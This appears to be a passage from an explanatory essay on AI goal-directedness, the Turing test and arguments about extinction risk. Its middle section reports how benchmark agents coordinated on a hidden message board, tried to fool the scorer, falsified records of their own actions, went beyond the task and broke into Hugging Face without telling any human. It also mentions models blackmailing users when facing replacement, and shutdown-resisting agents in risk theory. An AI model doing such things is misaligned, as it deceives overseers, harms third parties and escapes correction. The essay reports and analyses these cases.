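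The models' ranking in goal-directedness was roughly the same across the tasks, and it did not simply follow their ability. GPT-4o, for example, built a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. In another test, a large tower collapsed partway through, and most of the models that scored well on the main tasks were also more inclined to rebuild it. Rebuilding is close to the everyday sense of goal-directedness, since the model has to persist after a setback. Encouraging the models to "really go for it" improved their performance, but not to the level their abilities allowed.

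A model might do badly on the larger task because it cannot see how the parts fit together, not because it isn't trying. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the four main tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also ruled out the explanation that models get worse as the text they are working with grows longer, but they could not rule out a competing goal. Training may have taught the models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal effectively.

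The experiments used one toy world and left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends the approach by changing the agent's environment and examining the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. This could help when several goals would explain the same actions.

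Everitt and colleagues point out that pursuing a long-term goal by unethical or unsafe means requires excessive goal-directedness. In their terms, a person who wants money but won't commit fraud to get it is only partly goal-directed. In 2025, most of the models they tested would not take a few extra measurements of a block, but a year later some agents were excessively goal-directed.

### The breach of Hugging Face

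In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

Instead, about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent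 six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day. An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

The trouble started with tasks that seemed to have no solution. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort.

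The agents on the board soon had a shortcut for producing the flags. But after reading the benchmark's published paper, they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and to fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They therefore worked together to find a general way to fool the scorer, which would help every agent with an impossible task. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts they succeeded in small tests.

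According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents hoped to find other runs of the test there that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and the solutions or records for about 30.

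The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, not the method, so several days of work did not improve their scores.

Besides sharing tips, the agents coordinated their work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the others information. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. METR's horizons describe agents working separately, so they would not have predicted this.

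Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it amounted to manipulating a real person. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent dismissed its doubts with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and no agent told one.

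The researchers could not question the internal model themselves, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although it had taken part in the incident. They warn that it made mistakes and may have presented the agents' reasoning too charitably or exaggerated how well they coordinated, so the counts of motives are approximate. The evidence that the agents aimed to fool the scorer is stronger, because that aim appears in their messages, their reasoning and days of actions, whereas LaMDA's fear of being switched off appeared only in its answers.

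The agents did not need to pass for human to do any of this. A typical message on the board read "I_accidentally_impersonated_and_triggered_node4_due_handle_confusion", which would quickly give away a machine in a Turing test. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing trying to understand what the agents were saying, a task Turing had joked would keep people busy.

### Two readings of the breach

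On one view, the agents were just pursuing their task too literally. Fortune (2026) wrote in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. OpenAI said the models had acted only to solve the evaluation problem.

OpenAI's account offers a mechanism for this view by classing the main behaviour as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended. An older example is a program trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to circle and collect the same targets without finishing the race. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had then reinforced it. In later tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure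 when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. The behaviour therefore looks more like a bad habit, which better training and supervision might correct, than a fixed ambition.

These agents were pursuing the score and treated their instructions as an obstacle, so it isn't quite accurate to say they took them literally. The instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and an agent that took this literally would have reported that the task was impossible. Many also knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds, since they wrote so before they went ahead.

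Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". The risk theorists thought a machine could be dangerous without malice or a goal it had invented itself. The paperclip maximizer, for example, got its goal from a factory owner. Many of the agents also sought generally useful means, as instrumental convergence predicts. In the same sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own task and were looking for access and information that might be useful to the group.

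In other respects the agents didn't behave like the machine that theorists described. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off, but some of these agents gave up their own runs for the group. This is still consistent with instrumental convergence, since an agent with no hope of passing loses little by stopping. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, some waited or told the others that their access had gone, although agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. They tried much more to deceive automatic checks than to deceive people. They also changed direction easily. One agent stopped because it thought it lacked permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. An agent that adopts goals this readily is hard to describe as having one lasting goal, but it isn't necessarily safer.

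The harm was also far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The incident is still relevant to that premise, because a problem with what the agents were pursuing led them to gain power over other people's computers that nobody had intended. It is much weaker evidence for the fifth premise, that such power-seeking would grow until people could not stop it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

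The two views agree on most of the facts and differ over what more capable agents would do. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible, which should work if the cause was a habit that training rewarded. A risk theorist could reply that making the behaviour a hundred times rarer is not enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. The main message board in July began with a single agent asking for help.

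## How Turing-test results were used in the extinction debate

The investigators of the July breach could read what OpenAI's agents wrote to one another and check it against what the agents did. Public arguments about AI and extinction have usually relied on much less evidence. Writers on both sides have often turned to the Turing test, which most readers have heard of.

### Goostman and SkyNet

Kevin Warwick, the University of Reading professor who organised the 2014 contest, declared that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a blog post from a few days later, argues that Goostman imitated people about as poorly as many earlier chatbots, and that Turing had in mind a stricter standard, under which nobody could tell the machine's conversation from a person's.

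In his New Yorker essay *What Comes After the Turing Test?* (2014), Marcus wrote that Goostman's victory revealed "the ease with which we can fool others" and not "the advent of SkyNet", the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In an NPR interview from the same month, *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he agreed that the Turing test was "kind of a gullibility test". He allowed that the result was a small sign of progress, but not towards machines that really understand us.

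He was right about Goostman, whose programmers had written diversions to get it through a five-minute chat. But the SkyNet remark doesn't address the risk theorists' argument. Omohundro and Bostrom had reasoned from what would help a capable planner reach its goal, and neither assumed that the machine could chat well.

Other people did connect the test with the danger. The Conversation's *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?*, also from that week, claims that passing a genuine Turing test would be enough to launch the Singularity, when machine intelligence would grow exponentially. It supports this with Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. It does not count Goostman's result as a genuine pass, and suggests that writing software to model a human brain might take 500 years.

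Someone who held this view and believed the headlines had a reason to worry. Marcus's explanation of the trick removed that reason, but it gave them no reason to worry less than they did before the headlines.

Marcus reprinted the SkyNet passage in 2025 in his reply to the GPT-4.5 result, under the subtitle "Don't panic". He added that current systems still lack a lot, particularly in reasoning, planning and common sense. This could be a reason for calm, but it is a separate claim for which the Turing test is no evidence. The claim was also becoming weaker, since o1-preview had solved nearly all the plain Blocksworld planning problems the previous autumn.

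### Bengio and the pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. AI as Normal Technology's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* quotes the letter's main questions, which are whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of our civilization.

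In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained why he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. He wrote that the largest models now passed the test, and that we had crossed a critical threshold because machines could converse with us and pretend to be human. He cited no experiment, and the claim was somewhat premature, because judges in Jones and Bergen's public game still judged real people to be human more often than they did GPT-4.

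Bengio's stated worries differed from the letter's question about nonhuman minds. He feared that people would use machines that could pass the Turing test for political manipulation, especially disinformation, and that powerful tools would concentrate power in a few hands. He denied that the letter predicted an autonomous GPT-4 that would threaten humanity, and said that calling GPT-4 autonomous would be "technically wrong". The likely danger, he wrote, was what people with bad intentions, or people who did not understand the consequences, could do with these tools and their successors. He added that nobody could guarantee that dangerous autonomous systems would not follow in the foreseeable future, but he did not base this on the Turing test.

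Turing-test results are reasonable evidence that people could misuse AI. A machine that can pretend to be a person is useful to someone who wants thousands of fake people, and whoever uses it supplies the goal.

Bengio used premises other than Turing-test results when he argued that people might lose control of AI. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee in July that a system's goals are separate from its skill at achieving them. He compared this to a contract in which Company A specifies what it wants and Company B supplies the competence. No contract can cover every circumstance, so B can follow the wording and still not deliver what A wanted. Bengio argued that specifying an AI system's goals has the same problem, and that nobody had solved it. A system might also conclude that it must not be turned off to reach the goal people gave it,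 and come into conflict with anyone who tried to shut it down.

The step about being turned off is an instrumental convergence argument, which would apply equally well to a system that could not hold a conversation. The testimony mentions Turing's test in a separate passage about how quickly AI was advancing.

### From the ELIZA effect to "fantasy"

Some of the strongest critics of the pause letter objected that it took chatbots too seriously. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Three days after the letter appeared, Bender and her co-authors replied on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They said that language like the letter's inflates what automated systems can do, deceives people into thinking there is a sentient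 being behind the text, and "misattributes agency". They asked regulators to ignore "imaginary" digital minds and concentrate on present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

Their best argument, which Bender (2026) sets out in detail in *Artificial Intelligence*, is about how people understand language. Research in linguistics suggests that readers infer what a writer meant, rather than simply unpacking a meaning the writer put into the words, as is commonly thought. They consider what they believe about the writer and what the writer probably knows about them, then ask what this person must have been trying to convey. Making sense of any text therefore involves imagining a mind behind it. We do this automatically, so we also do it when a program produced the text, "imagining a mind that isn't there". A chat window in which the program takes turns and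 calls itself "I" makes the illusion stronger. Bender concludes that the Turing test requires only the ability to simulate conversation, though she grants that in 1950 open-ended conversation would have seemed a very good sign of thought.

Readers tend to imagine a mind behind fluent text. This explains much of the evidence from ELIZA, LaMDA and Sydney, and it is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot wants something. But because readers would form that impression whether or not there was a mind, other evidence is needed to show that a system has no goals and does no planning.

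Bender argues that language models only manipulate linguistic form, and that claims about their abilities extrapolate from finite sets of test questions. Testers may be reading reasoning into a system that repeatedly outputs likely next words. This is a fair warning about tests in which a person judges how thoughtful an answer seems. It has less force against the planning results, because a program rather than a person checks the Blocksworld plans, and against the July breach, because the intrusion into someone else's servers happened regardless of how anyone interpreted the messages.

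Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They write that language models have no understanding of their text, "let alone the ability to reason", and call the extinction scenario "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue and destroying humanity". Calling the scenario a fantasy is a claim about what machines could ever do, but their description of language models covers only the systems of the time. Even if that description is accurate, somebody might build a capable planner by other means.

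Part of the disagreement is about consciousness. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* reports that Bender sees little in common between today's tools and the thinking, feeling AIs of fiction, and that she dismisses the idea that algorithms will burst into consciousness and decide to kill us all. Carlsmith's premises do not require AI to become conscious.

Bender and Hanna also question the motives of people who warn of extinction. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", since a company that calls its product powerful enough to kill everyone is still calling it powerful. According to their book *The AI Con*, quoted by Religion News Service, nearly all "AI Doomers" think AI development is a net good, and many have built careers on it. By May 2026 Bender was calling AI companies' warnings part of a "pattern of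 unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Companies have an interest in sounding powerful, which is a good reason to want independent evidence for what they say. That interest doesn't make their claims false, and Wiener and Good published their warnings in the 1960s, before any company sold chatbots.

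Bender's point about responsibility is stronger. She objects to sentences in which a computer system acts on its own, because they leave out the people who built and used it. OpenAI chose to run its agents with reduced safeguards, and calling the July breach something "the AI" did can hide that choice. But nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, so an account of the breach has to describe the agents' reasoning to explain what happened, as well as name the company as accountable.

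### The Nature comment of 2026

In the Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that the evidence clearly shows it does. Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones, though all of them worked at UC San Diego. Johnson, writing for the university, notes that the four were discussing the question when the GPT-4.5 result came out.

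Some writers treated a Turing-test pass as the lowest of three tiers of evidence, covering basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They argued that leading models had reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third. They also argued that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that fairness requires us to judge machines in the same way.

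In a passage of their comment reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues write that present-day models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do", and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They say such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence does not require autonomy.

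Philosophers disagreed sharply about whether LLMs had human-level intelligence. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini thought they had reached it more than two years earlier, and the next commenter wrote "No, of course not." On Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because Block's lookup table could handle any typed task without being intelligent.

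Maudlin then explained why it isn't biased to treat people and machines differently. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that something is a real piece of fruit, but it would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had spent a long time making things that only look like fruit. We infer intelligence from behaviour because intelligence is usually the best explanation, and the inference has to take account of everything we know about where the behaviour came from. We know that a human speaker has a human brain and grew up among other people, and that engineers built a language model and trained it on human text.

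A Turing-test pass is weak evidence of planning. When a person keeps up a conversation, we can assume they can do much else, because in people these abilities come together. We can't assume this of a machine that learned conversation directly from examples. Maudlin was asked whether any performance could convince him of intelligence, and said that output alone never could. But his argument doesn't settle whether a machine is dangerous, because that depends on its output, as with Block's imagined robot.

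Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, that language models can reach the same judgments as people through different processes. In one study they cite, models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often held back or lowered their confidence, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. The paper also cites the chatbot Eugene Goostman as proof that machines can pass the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges.

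The critics' main complaint was about the definition of intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that current models fall short of that standard because they "lack persistent goals", struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend heavily on people to set up and correct their work. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, also thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. He said that if a student had dismissed this idea as briefly as Chen and colleagues did, he would have asked for much more argument.

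The two sides in Nature mostly agreed that the models of early 2026 did not set their own goals, but they disagreed about whether a system without its own goals can count as generally intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the comment, criticizes the question more than the argument. The choice of definition does not affect the extinction risk, because the machine can do the same things under either one.

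The agreement was also less reassuring than it looks. Chen and colleagues meant that the models do not start work unprompted, but neither does the paperclip maximizer, and neither did OpenAI's agents in July. Those agents still spent days pursuing an aim nobody had given them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems lack persistent goals, although some of them were easily redirected. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues don't think growing autonomy makes AI systems more intelligent, but do consider it an urgent reason for responsible design and shared governance.

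One commenter on Daily Nous asked whether models that had apparently tried to blackmail their users were a plausible case of agency. Another replied that he had seen credulous journalism about this but no experiments. Anthropic had published its experiments on models facing replacement the year before, and these were much more relevant to the question of agency than any Turing-test pass rate.

### What a pass should do to a probability

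A likelihood ratio makes it possible to say how much a Turing-test pass should change anyone's mind. All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that before hearing about any test, a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that "dangerous planners" are near, meaning AI systems that plan and act well enough to threaten human control. She then has to estimate two things:

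- how probable a pass is if dangerous planners are near. She says 0.9. It is not 1, because such planners might be bad at small talk, as MuZero is.
- how probable a pass is if they are not near. She says 0.75, because companies have trained models on enormous amounts of human conversation, and a good persona prompt does much of the rest.

The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. To use it, she writes her 10% as odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies by the ratio:

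new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1/9) × 1.2 ≈ 0.133

Odds of 0.133 are a probability of about 12%. In 1,000 worlds like ours, dangerous planners would be near in 100, and a pass would occur in 90 of those. A pass would also occur in 675 of the other 900. Dangerous planners would therefore be near in 90 of the 765 worlds with a pass, or about 12%.

In 2015 she might have answered the second question very differently. If she believed, like the author in The Conversation, that a machine needs nearly full human intelligence to pass, she might have put the chance of a pass without dangerous planners at only 0.2.

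| Assumption | Pass if planners are near | Pass if they are not | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation needs general intelligence (2015) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 33% |
| Conversation can come without it (today) | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 12% |

On the 2015 assumption, she should have more than tripled her estimate after the same headline. That assumption was reasonable at the time. Only people had ever held a good open-ended conversation, and people can also plan, so it was natural to expect machines to gain both abilities together.

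Machines have since passed the Turing test without the abilities people feared. GPT-4 often passed for human while it was still a poor planner, and GPT-4.5 passed far more often when given a persona prompt, which did not improve its planning. Both results raise the probability that a machine would pass even if no dangerous planners existed.

The planning tests and the comparison of prompts give a reason to change the 0.2 to 0.75 after the event, because they are separate evidence about how the machines passed. They would have been just as informative to someone who hoped for the opposite conclusion. If the only reason for the change were that a machine had passed and nothing terrible had followed, it would be an excuse for ignoring an unwelcome result.

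A ratio of 1.2 is slightly above 1, so a pass never makes dangerous planners less likely, even if the test is a poor one. A failure would have changed her estimate more. If no machine could pass by now, the ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, and her 10% would fall to about 4%. She expected a pass whether or not such planners were close, but a failure would have been mildly surprising if they were.

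These figures are for short chats with ordinary judges. An hour-long test like the one Yudkowsky described in 2016 would have a much higher ratio.

### Surprise and persuasion

A pass is more informative if it comes much earlier than expected. Bengio wrote in 2023 that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year before, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his mind. He told the Senate that he used to think human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but now thought it was between a few years and a couple of decades away. He was surprised partly by systems that could feel human in conversation. He thought they were still below human level because they lacked some aspects of reasoning, but he suspected that researchers were close to a breakthrough there. OpenAI released o1-preview 14 months after his testimony, which suggests that he was right to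 take the surprise seriously.

This argument treats the date of the pass as evidence. Suppose someone in 2015 gave a machine a 60% chance of passing by 2025 if AI was advancing quickly and a 15% chance if it was advancing slowly. A pass by 2025 would then be four times as probable under fast progress, which would also bring other abilities closer, including planning. These numbers are also invented, and the conclusion depends entirely on the forecast. Marcus told NPR in 2014 that machines able to interact with us like the one in the film *Her* might take 40 or 50 years, so the fluency of today's chatbots ought to have surprised him at least a little. Someone who had trusted Turing's forecast of about the year 2000 would have considered GPT-4.5 25 years late.

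Surprise at the speed of AI progress should also count only once. Someone who had watched GPT-4 write working programs in 2023 already knew that progress was fast, and learned little more about its speed from a Turing test two years later.

Humanlike conversation also matters for persuasion, one of the abilities on Carlsmith's list. A system that exists only as software needs people to do physical things for it. In his testimony, Bengio imagined an AI system that orders DNA online and hires people, who might not realise their role, to help assemble a deadly pathogen. Such a system would do better if the people it hired took it for an ordinary employer, and a high Turing-test pass rate is some evidence that it could pass as one.

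Still, a judge in a Turing test risks nothing by being wrong, while someone who sends money or takes a strange job has a reason to be careful. A system may not need to pass for human to influence someone. Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a program, and he still took its side against his employer. The pass rate therefore bears on how much harm a system could do through people if it, or somebody using it, had a harmful goal, but it is hardly evidence that the system has such a goal.

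People may also give authority to an AI that does not want power, plan for it or fool anyone. In September 2025, for example, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions about public tenders, which he said was meant to avoid corruption. Bender cites this as a case of officials using a machine to avoid judgments that voters elected them to make. It supports her worry about accountability, and it should also concern people who fear losing control of AI, because a later system with worse objectives could inherit the same authority.
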